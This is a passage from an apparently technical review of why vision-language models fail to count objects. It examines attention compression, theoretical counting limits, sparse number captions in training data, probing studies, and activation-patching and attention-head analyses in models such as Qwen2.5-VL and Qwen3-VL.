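| Background weight $c = 100$ | 0.0097 | 0.0092 | 0.0083 |
| Evenly over 576 tokens | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The step from $n$ to $n+1$ is largest when the background weight is $c=\sqrt{n(n+1)}$, where the step is about $1/(4n+2)$. The step from nine to ten therefore can't exceed 0.026, however the head divides its attention.

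Later layers can always separate two numbers if the step between their outputs is more than twice the largest disturbance from other sources. With $c=1$ and disturbances of up to 0.02, the model can tell three from four but not reliably four from five. This resembles a subitizing limit only because the noise level was chosen to produce it. With disturbances of up to 0.005, the limit would be nine.

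Che, Quan and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. They consider one head that reads $M$ visual tokens, of which $n$ each contain one object, and let $r$ be the weight of an object token relative to a background token. The total weight on objects is

$$A(n)=\frac{nr}{M+n(r-1)},$$

which is the same as $n/(n+c)$ with $c=(M-n)/r$. With five dots among 576 tokens, $c$ equals 1 when the head weights a dot about 570 times as heavily as a blank token. The researchers prove that the steps shrink as $n$ grows whenever $r$ is greater than 1. The internal vectors for neighbouring numbers then move closer together in the same proportion, so reading out the exact number requires an ever more sensitive decoder. They call this attention compression.

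The proof assumes that all objects have identical vectors, that the background is uniform and that nothing else reaching the decoder depends on the number of objects. A real model has hundreds of attention heads, and Che, Quan and colleagues acknowledge that other heads or differences between objects could preserve the information that one head compresses.

Their measurements on Qwen3-VL-8B are consistent with compression. For images of 1 to 10 polygons, they took the model's last-layer vector for each image and computed a silhouette score, which is high when vectors for the same number of polygons lie close together and far from those for any other number. The average score was 0.48 over all ten numbers but 0.32 among six to ten. The model also tended to count more accurately for numbers with higher scores (correlation 0.78).

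This doesn't show that attention caused the overlap, because earlier errors, including poor individuation of the polygons, carry through to the last layer. The score also falls if images of the same number vary more, even when the distance between neighbouring numbers stays the same.

The error patterns offer another test. If a decoder inverts $n/(n+c)$ correctly but the output has a small constant noise $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its estimates is about

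$$\sigma\,\frac{(n+c)^2}{c}.$$

For large $n$ this error grows with the square of the number, whereas under Weber's law it grows in proportion to the number. Relative precision should therefore get worse for larger sets, as Fu and colleagues observed in their stronger models beyond 20 objects. But such a model would overcount on average, and most models undercount. With $c=1$ and nine objects, for example, an output 0.02 too high decodes to 11.5 and one 0.02 too low decodes to 7.3. A decoder that favours the small numbers most common in its training data could reverse this bias, so compression may explain the errors only in combination with the training data.

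### What a transformer can count in principle

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) derived limits for a text version of the problem. A transformer reads a sequence of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $m$ and has to report how often the last token occurs. It represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers.

If $d$ is at least $m$, a single layer with one head can count exactly in a sequence of any length. Each kind of token gets its own axis in the vector space, and the head weights all positions equally, so its output is a histogram of the sequence. A small feed-forward network then selects the entry for the token being counted. Because the head averages, the histogram contains proportions, so the model also needs the sequence length. Without positional information, a layer gives the same output for a sequence and for that sequence written twice. This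 is not a problem for images of one fixed size, because the number of visual tokens is always the same.

If the vocabulary size $m$ is larger than $d$, the axes can't all be at right angles, so tokens of one kind add noise to the entries for others. Yehudai and colleagues show that when $m$ is at least $2d$, some sequences produce an error of order $\sqrt{n}$ in this histogram.

In the other construction Yehudai and colleagues consider, the last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are $k$ copies, each gets a weight of about $1/k$, and a marker on the last position lets the model read that weight. The weight follows the same curve as before, with the marked copy acting as a background of weight 1. The network still has to turn $1/k$ back into $k$, and they prove that this takes a feed-forward layer whose width grows in proportion to the sequence length.

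They also have a result for transformers with any number of layers. It assumes that the token vectors have length at most $R$, that the value matrices amplify their inputs by at most $K_1$, and that the feed-forward layers amplify differences between inputs by at most $K_2$. With $H$ heads and $L$ layers, there is then a sequence of $N+1$ tokens on which the count is wrong by at least

$$\frac{N}{2}-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

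The proof uses two tokens whose vectors lie close together. The model should answer about $N$ when the sequence repeats the queried token, and almost zero when it repeats the other one. But if the network can't amplify the small difference between these inputs enough, its outputs will be nearly the same.

This bound is very weak for sequences as short as an image. With a vocabulary of 152,064, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and assuming vectors of 4,000 numbers, the second term is about 335 times $(HK_1K_2)^L R$. The first term is only 288 for 576 tokens, so the guaranteed minimum error is zero unless the model's weights are unusually small.

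Visual tokens don't come from a fixed vocabulary either. The nearest equivalent of $m$ is the number of different things an image can contain, which is close to two for black dots on white. The histogram construction could count those dots exactly, so these theorems give no reason to expect a model to fail at five dots. They predict more difficulty with many kinds of objects and long sequences. In experiments on small transformers, Yehudai and colleagues found that errors rose steadily with vocabulary size, and more slowly in models with larger vectors.

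Other theoretical work also suggests that transformers can count well beyond four. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds the product of two others. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) considers a model that adds one to an internal counter at each layer. Such a model can't count much beyond its number of layers, or a fixed multiple of it. If the 28-layer decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted this way, its limit would be about 28 or more.

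Proofs that suitable weights exist don't show that training will find them. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that transformers with one or two layers struggled to count beyond the numbers they were trained on. Models with four layers succeeded, but only when their position encoding suited the particular task.

Training also made a large difference when Yehudai and colleagues asked four small language models to count tokens and answer immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 made far smaller errors, which the researchers attribute to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. All four models are transformers, so averaging by attention can't explain the difference between them.

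### Captions that say "many"

Vision-language models learn much of the connection between images and number words from captions. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) was an early attempt to explain counting failures by what those captions leave out. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions, and LLaVA and many other models use its image encoder or a similar one. The paper found that captions for images with more than six objects usually use a phrase like "a group of" or "many" instead of a number.

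They measured the shortage by filtering LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They kept an image only if its caption had a number word from "two" to "ten" and an object detector found exactly that many of the most common object. This left more than 158,000 images for "two" and only about 100 for "ten". Under the $1/n^2$ rule that the single-system account uses for human needs, "two" would be 25 times as common as "ten", but here it was more than 1,500 times as common. The filter probably exaggerates the difference, because a detector is more likely to miss an object among ten than among two.

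Images for the larger numbers also included fewer real scenes and more flat, simple collections, such as sets of icons. A model that learned "nine" mainly from rows of buttons might not recognise nine people on a beach.

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* also attributes CLIP's counting failures to its training task, which is to pick the right caption for an image from many. If only one caption mentions zebras, CLIP can pick it by recognising a zebra and gains little from counting how many there are. On this view, adding more captions with numbers would help little unless CLIP also had to choose between captions that differ only in the number.

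Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people leave numbers out of captions because speakers tend to give only the information their audience needs, and few readers care whether a photograph shows six cats or seven. They searched several training datasets for counting words and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimate that 1.7 percent of captions in LAION-2B actually state how many objects are visible, compared with 6.0 percent of the training data for LLaVA-1.5 and 16.8 percent for Molmo, an open model.

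Even 1.7 percent of two billion captions is more than 30 million, so the training data has plenty of examples of counting but lacks examples of larger numbers. Collecting more captions of the same kind leaves the proportions unchanged. Kamath and colleagues extrapolated from CLIP models of different sizes and concluded that matching people on their tests by scale alone would take an impractical amount of data or number of parameters.

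But scarcity can't be the only cause. Che, Quan and colleagues trained their small vision transformers on the same number of images for each count from 1 to 10, and the transformers still did 17 points worse on the larger counts.

Image generators give a similar result. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frequency of a number in LAION-2B captions correlated with how accurately Stable Diffusion 3 drew that many objects. To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers trained generators from scratch on rendered scenes of 1 to 10 spheres. Some training sets had the same number of images for each count, and others had the skewed frequencies of the web captions. With little training data, the complexity of the scene affected accuracy more than the skew did. Drawing objects is a different task from counting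 them, but the result is a reason not to assume that a correlation between frequency and accuracy is causal, since larger numbers are both rarer and harder.

### A limit inherited from captions

Of the three explanations, only the training data show a sharp change near the number where models begin to miscount. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* filtered a larger web collection to build its training set and found enough images to sample about 37,000 for each number from "two" to "six", but only about 7,000 in total for "seven". The number of available images therefore fell at least fivefold from "six" to "seven", and by about the same factor again from "seven" to "ten". A model that depended on such captions should become unreliable at around seven, which is slightly later than the 2024 models did but close to the ranges of 6 and 7 for the two Qwen3-VL models.

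The match could be a coincidence. Current models train on much more than web captions, and nobody has published the same frequencies for Qwen3-VL's training data. But the small model that Pang and colleagues trained counted perfectly up to 49, the largest count in its training data, and failed at 50, which shows that a counting limit can closely follow the data.

If captions do set the limit, that may explain why it resembles human subitizing. People can see at a glance that a photograph shows three dogs, so they can easily write "three", but they would have to stop and count seven. A model trained on their captions would be accurate on roughly the numbers that people recognise effortlessly, without having a comparable mechanism. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by training a model on captions in which large numbers are common and small ones rare, and seeing whether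 the accurate range shifts.

The scarcity of training examples and attention compression both increase gradually with the number of objects, but together they could make accuracy drop more sharply than either would alone. In the illustration with $c=1$, the step from six to seven objects is about nine times smaller than the step from one to two, so the decoder has to be more precise where it has fewer examples to learn from. Neither trend sets a fixed limit on counting, which fits the finding that some Gemini models remain reliable up to 150 dots, although they may do this by counting step by step.

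The explanations also imply that the number is lost at different points in the model. If tokens are the cause, the vision encoder's output should already fail to distinguish the objects. If attention compression is the cause, the encoder's output would still distinguish them, and neighbouring totals would become hard to tell apart only when the decoder combines the objects. If the model had too few captions to learn from, the correct number could still be represented in the decoder's later layers but not be connected to the right word.

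## Probing studies of whether the count is present inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't reveal where the model lost the number, or whether it ever had it. To find out, researchers train probes to predict the number of objects from the model's internal vectors. A typical linear probe takes a vector $h$ and picks the number

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c).$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c$, one set for each possible number $c$, but not the model itself. If the probe then predicts the right number for new images, the vector contains enough information for a simple formula to recover the number.

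A probe's success in recovering the count is limited evidence that the model uses it. The image already determines how many objects it shows, so later layers can't add information about the number, only make it easier or harder to extract. Researchers also train the probe on correct counts, so it may find a pattern that the rest of the model never uses.

The result also depends on the probe's input. Predicting the total from a single vector tests whether the model has combined information about the objects, while probing each visual token separately tests only whether the model represents what is at each location.

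### Go boards with more stones than the model can name

Pang and colleagues used the second kind of probe on the small model they trained to count up to 49. Its images are Go boards of 19 by 19 points, with black stones to count and white stones to ignore. Each stone is as wide as one patch, so the vision encoder receives one patch for each of the 361 points. The numbers of black and white stones differ by up to 30, which stops the model from relying on how full the board is. The encoder and decoder each have two layers, with two attention heads per layer.

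The decoder first learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string of 361 characters, for up to 99 occurrences. The whole model then learned to count black stones on boards with at most 49 of them, while it continued to train on text. By the end, it had learned the right answer for strings in which the letter occurred 75 times, but its training had included no boards with 75 stones.

The model never counted the stones correctly on boards with more than 49, although it counted letters perfectly up to 99. At 100 letters, its accuracy on text collapsed too. So it had not learned a general counting rule that it just failed to apply to images.

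To find out whether the encoder still registered the stones on fuller boards, the researchers trained a probe to decide from the encoder's output at one point whether a black stone was there. They applied it to every point and added up the results:

$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for point $i$, and $f$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. The probe's training boards had at most 49 black stones, but the sum matched the true number on boards with up to 120. Pang and colleagues call this sum the model's hidden number.

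They also checked whether the model's answers depend on the vectors that the probe picks out. On boards with up to 49 stones, they stopped the model from attending to the tokens of one to five black stones. With up to three stones masked, the answer fell by exactly the number of masked stones almost every time. With five masked, it did so about three quarters of the time.

In another test, the model received a board and a string of letters and had to decide whether there were as many letters as stones. Half of the pairs matched, and training again used boards with at most 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, where the model could never name the number, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, but on boards with more than 99 it did no better than guessing.

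The model's wrong answers clustered at 49, 5 and 6 rather than around the true number, and some replies were empty. The researchers also removed attention heads from the decoder one by one to find the smallest set that each task needed. In 74 percent of cases, the sets for counting stones and counting letters had no heads in common.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model perceives the stones and has a sense of their number, but can't connect it to the right number word. They attribute this to separate representations of quantity for images and text, and call the idea the fractured magnitude hypothesis.

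### Whether the small model has a total

The probe classifies each patch as black, white or empty, and the researchers add up its outputs, so the sum can't show that the model has a total. A black stone's patch looks the same on a board with 120 stones as on a board with 20, so it is not surprising that the probe still works on the fuller board. A probe trained on the raw pixels of each patch would presumably give the same sum without any model. The result shows that the encoder keeps the stones apart (individuation), but not that anything in the model represents the number 75.

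Pang and colleagues also report perfect accuracy for probes at every layer of the encoder and decoder, and take this as proof that the exact number survives to the final layer. They trained these probes on boards with at most 49 stones and tested them on boards with 50 to 99. A probe trained this way to classify totals would have no label for 75, so these probes presumably detect individual stones too. It is unsurprising that the stones stay detectable, because each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Information about a black stone remains in the vector unless a later layer cancels it, whether or not the model uses that information.

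The masking experiment is better evidence because it changes the model's answer. But hiding a stone's token is much like taking the stone off the board, and any accurate counter would then give a lower answer. The experiment mainly shows that information about each stone stays in that stone's own token. It also covered only boards within the trained range, so it doesn't show what the decoder does with 75 stones.

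The comparison task comes closest to testing for a total, because the decoder has to combine the stones itself. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the counts differed in non-matching pairs, which the paper does not state. For 75 stones, an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 11. If the non-matching strings were equally likely to have any number of letters from 0 to 99, the estimator could be right about 77 percent of the time by accepting every string within 18 letters of its estimate. If their lengths always differed from the number of stones by one, it would do no better than guessing.

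An accuracy just above 70 percent could therefore come from a rough sense of quantity. To show that the model has an exact total it can't name, the researchers would need high accuracy on pairs that differ by one or two. The paper's introduction gives 110 stones matched with 110 letters as an example of success, but the measured accuracy in that range was at chance.

The result on attention heads is also less striking than it seems, because the decoder has only four heads. The researchers found that the two tasks used different heads 74 percent of the time. If each task needed one head, picked at random, this would happen 75 percent of the time. If each task needed two, random choice would avoid overlap only 17 percent of the time, and 74 percent would be good evidence for separate circuits.

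The clustered errors may arise because the model writes numbers one digit at a time. In its training on boards, no two-digit answer began with a 5 or a 6, so any answer that began with either digit ended there. On a board with 53 stones, the model might correctly produce the 5 and then stop. If most of the 5s came from boards with 50 to 59 stones and most of the 6s from boards with 60 to 69, a rough total must have reached the output. That would support the researchers' conclusion better than the stone detector does. If each answer were equally common across all the fuller boards, the 5s and 6s would be default answers, as Pang and colleagues interpret them.

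### The same tests on Qwen3-VL-32B

The researchers repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6-by-6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The sum of the probe's outputs again stayed close to the true number of stones, with an average error below 0.1 at the end of the encoder, but the model's own answers drifted from the true number when there were more than four stones. Probes remained more than 99 percent accurate through the first 40 decoder layers and got slightly worse in the last 20 or so.

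When the model miscounted letters, it was off by a small amount, often exactly one, but its errors on boards varied widely. Pang and colleagues infer that the model follows a counting procedure for text and guesses for images.

The researchers do the adding here as well, and the parallel with the small model is incomplete. The small model failed at numbers it had never seen paired with an image, but Qwen3-VL-32B fails on many boards with eight stones although its training almost certainly included images of eight things. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it also counted correctly in about half of the photographs of 8 to 10 objects. A missing link between images and the word "eight" can't explain why it succeeds on those photographs and fails on the boards.

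The prompt also required the model to write out a short check before the answer, such as a count for each row. No row has more than six stones, so a model that counted every row correctly would only have to add small numbers. The model's errors could come from the row counts or from the addition, and the probe can't distinguish the two.

Pang and colleagues also claim that more training data alone will not solve the problem, and that models need a design or training method that makes images and text share one representation of number. Their experiments did not vary the amount of data. The small model counted perfectly for every number its training images covered, which suggests that wider coverage would have extended its range.

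The claim also has to be consistent with the two Gemini models that count up to 150 dots with 80 percent accuracy. These models may have counted in hidden reasoning, and it is not public whether scale, design or special training made the difference. But Qwen3-VL-32B could also write out its steps, and its accuracy was still close to zero by 15 stones, so whatever limits Qwen3-VL-32B does not limit all vision-language models.

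### Reading the total from a single vector

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, ran a stricter test in which the probe had to predict the total from one vector. Their images show one to nine identical shapes in the cells of a 9-by-9 grid on a black background. Each layout comes in 24 versions, one for every combination of four shapes and six colours. The layouts grow by one shape at a time, so every image with five shapes is an image with four plus one more.

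Seven models chose their answers from a list. Accuracy ranged from 21 percent for CLIP to 75 percent for PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. Shape affected accuracy more than colour did. InternVL3, for example, was right on 61 percent of the images with triangles and 35 percent of those with squares. Adding shapes that the models had to ignore lowered average accuracy by 14 to 23 points. The drop was largest when these shapes differed from the targets only in colour. Five of the seven models counted better when the targets were close together than when they were spread out.

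The researchers then probed the five models that generate text. At each decoder layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the count from the vector at the last position, where the model produces its answer. At the last layer, these probes were nearly perfect for all five models, but the models' own output layers did much worse from the same vector. In LLaVA-OneVision the difference was about 30 percentage points. Alghisi and colleagues conclude that the output layer is the main source of counting errors.

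The decoder has already combined the objects into one vector, so researchers don't have to add up separate detections. This result is therefore much better evidence that the model represents the total than the sum over a Go board is.

The near-perfect scores may still be too high. The images use only 729 layouts, 81 for each number, and each layout appears in all 24 versions. If a layout appeared in red in the training images and in blue in the test images, the probe could identify the layout rather than the number. Keeping all versions of a layout on the same side of each cross-validation split would prevent this, but the paper does not report whether this was done.

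In a more demanding test, Alghisi and colleagues retrained only the output layer of each model. The training images showed white shapes and coloured plus signs, and differed from the test images in both objects and layout. If the last vector holds the number in a general form, the new output layer should also be able to extract it for the test images. In a separate run, they trained and tested on PixMo-Count photographs with up to nine objects. The table gives exact accuracy in percent.

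| Model | Shapes, original | Shapes, retrained | Photographs, original | Photographs, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

On shapes, retraining the output layers raised accuracy by 17 points on average, so the original layers had failed to use some of the available information. But the average after retraining was 78 percent, well below the probes' near-perfect scores. Part of the probes' success therefore probably depended on the particular shapes and layouts in their training images.

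Retraining the output layer produced an average gain of only 4.5 points on photographs. A fault in that layer therefore explains little of the error on photographs, unless 3,000 training photographs were too few to correct it. The models may fail to find or separate the objects in real scenes, which retraining that layer can't fix.

### The true number and the model's own answer

If a model gives a wrong count even though its last vectors contain the right one, those vectors might contain both numbers. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for both numbers in two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of 1,170 synthetic images with one to nine objects, whose colours or shapes were either the same or varied. They also used CountBench, a set of photographs.

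Researchers trained probes on the vector at the last position to predict three targets: the true number, the model's own answer, and whether that answer was wrong. The number probes mostly scored above 80 percent, except for the simplest type, which fits a single straight line. Probes could read the true number in earlier layers than the model's answer, which suggests that the models represent the right number before they produce an answer.

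The error detectors were nearly perfect for the InternVL2 models, but this does not show that the models contain a signal that a particular answer is wrong. InternVL2-1B was wrong on about three quarters of the synthetic images. If it mostly fails on larger sets, a probe that can tell few objects from many would predict its errors well. The researchers score the detectors by F1, which balances false alarms against missed errors, and a detector that always predicted an error would score about 85 percent on this model. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers to images with the same number of objects.

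To compare the true number with the model's answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues measured whether the two probes read the same directions in the vector. They took the $k$ main directions from the weights of each probe, put them in the columns of two matrices, $U_{\text{true}}$ and $U_{\text{answer}}$, and calculated

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\left(U_{\text{true}}^{\top}U_{\text{answer}}\right),$$

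where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. The result is 1 if both probes use the same directions and 0 if their directions are at right angles. It was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher, but still limited, for the linear ones. The researchers conclude that the true number is present but only weakly connected to the directions that drive the answer.

This measure needs a baseline because even two probes trained on the true number from different starting points might not align. The vectors are so long that many different directions can separate the roughly 940 training images in a set. The main analysis does not report how closely such probes align. Qwen3-VL-8B provides another check because it was right on more than 90 percent of the images in two of the sets. In those sets, both probes learned from nearly the same labels, so a low score would reflect the method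 more than the model.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also changed the vectors directly, in InternVL2-1B only. If the model answered $\hat{y}$ and the true number was $y$, they pushed its vector $x$ away from the probe's direction for $\hat{y}$ and towards the one for $y$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y-w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat{y}}\rVert}.$$

Here $\text{RMS}(x)$ is the typical size of the numbers in $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent at the best strength. On two other sets it rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Pushing in random directions left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

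So these directions influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so the gain doesn't show that the count was present inside the model. They could test this by pushing the model towards a wrong number. If it gave that number just as readily, the intervention would simply be a way to control the output. Even when pushed towards the right answer, the model miscounted the objects in more than half of the images.

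In their final experiment, the researchers used the error detector to decide when to ask again. If it predicted an error, they told the model in a second prompt that its answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. The table shows the published accuracies, in percent, averaged over the four synthetic sets. It also includes two comparisons, in which the researchers challenged every answer or a random selection of the same size.

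| Model | First answer | Challenge flagged answers | Challenge random answers | Challenge every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| InternVL2-4B | 39.3 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 87.1 |

For three of the four models, challenging every answer works about as well as using the detector. The largest gain was on InternVL2-4B with varied colours and shapes, where the detector raised accuracy from 34.6 to 50.2 percent and challenging every answer raised it to 50.9 percent. The detector still saves computation, since the model has to answer fewer questions twice.

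Only InternVL2-1B clearly needs the detector. Some of its gain may come from the labelled images used to train the detector rather than from the model itself, because a correct warning rules out one of nine possible answers.

### Where good and bad counters differ

These studies mainly compare a model with its own probes. Fu and colleagues probed the seven models in NumerosityVLM layer by layer to compare strong and weak counters. At most stages, they averaged the vectors of all tokens and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the twelve numbers in their test, which ranged from 1 to 100.

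Probes could already read the number from early layers of the vision encoder, and by the end of the encoder they could do so in strong and weak models alike. The models differed in the later layers of the decoder, where the number stayed readable in strong models but quickly became harder to read towards the output in weak ones. Fu and colleagues infer that the gap between models comes mainly from the language part, though they stress that the evidence is correlational.

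The result for the encoder could also be explained by the area the dots cover. The probes' training images show coloured dots of a fixed size, so each extra dot covers another 0.24 percent of the canvas. An average over all patches reflects the total area covered, which is enough to distinguish the twelve numbers without separating individual dots. If a probe trained on these images still worked on the benchmark's images with a fixed total area, it would be detecting something closer to number.

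The difference in the decoder is harder to dismiss because both groups of models were given the same images. Weak decoders may lose the covered area as well as the number, but either way they lose a cue that would have helped them answer.

The researchers also looked at how each model's language part represents written numbers. They gave it the sentence "The number is n" for every number from 1 to 100 and measured how well the main direction of variation in the resulting vectors followed numerical order. The rank correlation averaged 0.92 for the four strong models and 0.64 for the three weak ones. InternVL3-1B reached 0.81 but had the lowest counting accuracy, so well-ordered number representations are evidently not enough for counting.

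*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* also reports that numbers emerge gradually, with small counts appearing in the lower layers. It reports that individual tokens carry information about their position in the count. That would be closer to a running total than to the separate stone detections on a Go board.

### Numbers that simple images give away

Che and colleagues argue that probing can't explain counting failures when the images are too simple, a criticism they direct at Alghisi and colleagues in particular. They write that a linear probe can easily exceed 99 percent accuracy on such images before the model has processed the input.

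They give no measurements to support this figure, but it could be true for plain dots because every black dot of the same size darkens a white canvas by the same amount. A linear probe on the raw pixels could count perfectly by adding up the darkness and dividing by that of one dot, without a vision encoder or a language decoder.

The objection applies less well to Alghisi and colleagues' images, because their shapes differ in area and brightness, so the same total could come from a few bright shapes or from more dark ones. Their PaliGemma 2 results also count against it. A probe on the average of the encoder's output was right only 51 percent of the time, while probes on the decoder reached 99 percent. A linear probe could not easily read the number when it entered the decoder, so the decoder must have made it readable. The objection is stronger for the other four models, where a probe could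 generally read the number from the encoder's output.

Several controls would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the images alone. Researchers could train the same probe on the raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the model, and credit the trained model only with accuracy above these baselines. They could vary the size of the objects so that total area no longer predicts the number. They could also test the probe on layouts and kinds of object absent from its training, ideally including photographs. For each true number of objects, the probe's accuracy should not drop much on images that the model miscounts.

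Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) built some of these controls into *RepProbe*, a study of video. They asked models how many times an action repeats in a clip, for 1 to 20 repetitions. In their 10,000 synthetic clips, a single property such as a disc's size or position changes periodically, and every clip lasts four seconds, so clip length does not indicate the count. For real exercise videos, they never put clips from the same source in both the training and test sets.

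A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the number much more accurately than the models reported it, and the models' answers clustered on a few numbers. The gap between readable and reported counts therefore extends beyond still images of simple shapes. Khoshnoodi and Bargal caution that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Che and colleagues found that the image tokens lose most of their influence on the answer after about the fifteenth of 28 decoder layers, so a probe that finds objects in those tokens in later layers may be reading information that no longer affects the answer.

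## Causal tracing of how the count reaches the answer

Activation patching can show whether a model uses a number that a probe finds in its vectors. Researchers replace some of the vectors from one image with those from another and check whether the answer changes.

### Five dots inside a three-dot image

Che and colleagues made pairs of images that share a layout but differ in the number of dots, for example three in one and five in the other. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the five-dot image and saved the vectors from every decoder layer. Then they ran it on the three-dot image, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at certain positions with the saved ones and ran the remaining layers as usual. If the model now outputs five, those positions at that layer held the information that decided the answer.

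The researchers did this for 100 pairs, one layer at a time. They compared several groups of positions, including the image tokens, the user's instruction and the last token of the prompt, which marks the start of the model's reply. Their measure, the overwrite rate, is the share of pairs in which the answer switches to the number in the other image.

Before layer 15, replacing the image tokens had a strong and steady effect. From layer 15 on, that effect dropped sharply, while the effect of replacing the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Replacing the instruction made almost no difference at any layer. Che and colleagues conclude that the number passes directly from the image tokens to the last prompt token in layers 15 to 22, a step they call a handover.

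The design guarantees part of this result. Replacing all the image tokens before the first layer is the same as showing the model the other image. The model computes its first output token from the last prompt token's vector alone, so replacing that vector after the last layer must change the answer. The high overwrite rate therefore had to shift from the image tokens to the last prompt token somewhere between the two. The experiment shows where this shift happens, and that the number isn't stored in the instruction tokens on the way.

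A second method, the logit lens, supports this timing. It applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. At the position that produces the answer, the correct number entered the ten highest-scoring tokens between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28.

In InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, influence also shifted from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens lost their influence, but the last prompt token didn't gain it. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA never fully developed this route in training. A simpler explanation may be that LLaVA generates a separate token for a space before the digit. The number would then be its second output token, so the last prompt token wouldn't have to contain it.

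### Attention heads that carry the number

Che and colleagues also used the 100 pairs to replace the output of one attention head at a time, and measured how much each replacement changed the difference between the two numbers' scores. By their threshold, 43 of the decoder's 784 heads (5.5 percent) were important for counting.

To find out what these heads contribute, they built HeadLens, which translates the output of a single head into words. It relies on the fact that the output of an attention layer is a sum with one term for each head. If $h_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $W_i$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that applies to it, the head's term is $h_iW_i$. HeadLens turns this term into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

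$$p_i = \text{softmax}\big(U\,T(h_iW_i)+b\big).$$

$U$ and $b$ belong to the model's own output layer. The researchers train a separate correction $T$ for each layer, because vectors in earlier layers are not yet in the form that the output layer uses. They then look at the ten most probable tokens. The table shows six of the twenty most important heads.

| Head | Importance | Attention on the image | Correct number in top ten | Correct number ranked first |
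|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.15 | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.29 | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 83% | 55% |

Che and colleagues divide the counting heads into two groups. Routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend strongly to the image and bring information about the objects to the last prompt token. Aggregation heads attend less to the image, and HeadLens often translates their output into the correct number. For a three-dot image, the top token for head 26 in layer 26 was the Chinese character for "three".

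The boundary between the groups is not sharp. The main text describes routing heads as ones whose output HeadLens translates into numbers, while the appendix says that these heads don't directly encode numbers. In the appendix, a head is a routing head if more than half of its attention is on the image, and an aggregation head if it ranks the correct number first on more than 10 percent of images. Head 23 in layer 19 and head 13 in layer 22 meet both thresholds. The 10 percent threshold is very low, since the images show one to ten dots and a head that always gave the same number would reach it. The table seems to show a gradual change from heads that read the image to heads that write a number.

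These results can also be explained without the aggregation heads adding anything up. Head 26 in layer 26 hardly attends to the image, and the correct number can already be among the most likely tokens several layers earlier, so the head may only output, as a word, a number that was already computed. The head's importance is still well supported, because an alternative method that trains a separate translator for every head also identifies heads 24 to 26 in layer 26, the three most important heads in the patching experiment.

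HeadLens also suggests roles for some other heads. In layer 1, the heads that focus most on objects produce words for colours and shapes. One head in layer 23 produces numbers mixed with other words, such as "unnecessary" for a single dot and the Chinese for "difficult" or "impossible" for larger sets. Che and colleagues call it a difficulty-aware head, but it may instead respond to the number of dots, which rises with difficulty in these images. Comparing easy and hard images with the same number of dots would distinguish between these explanations.

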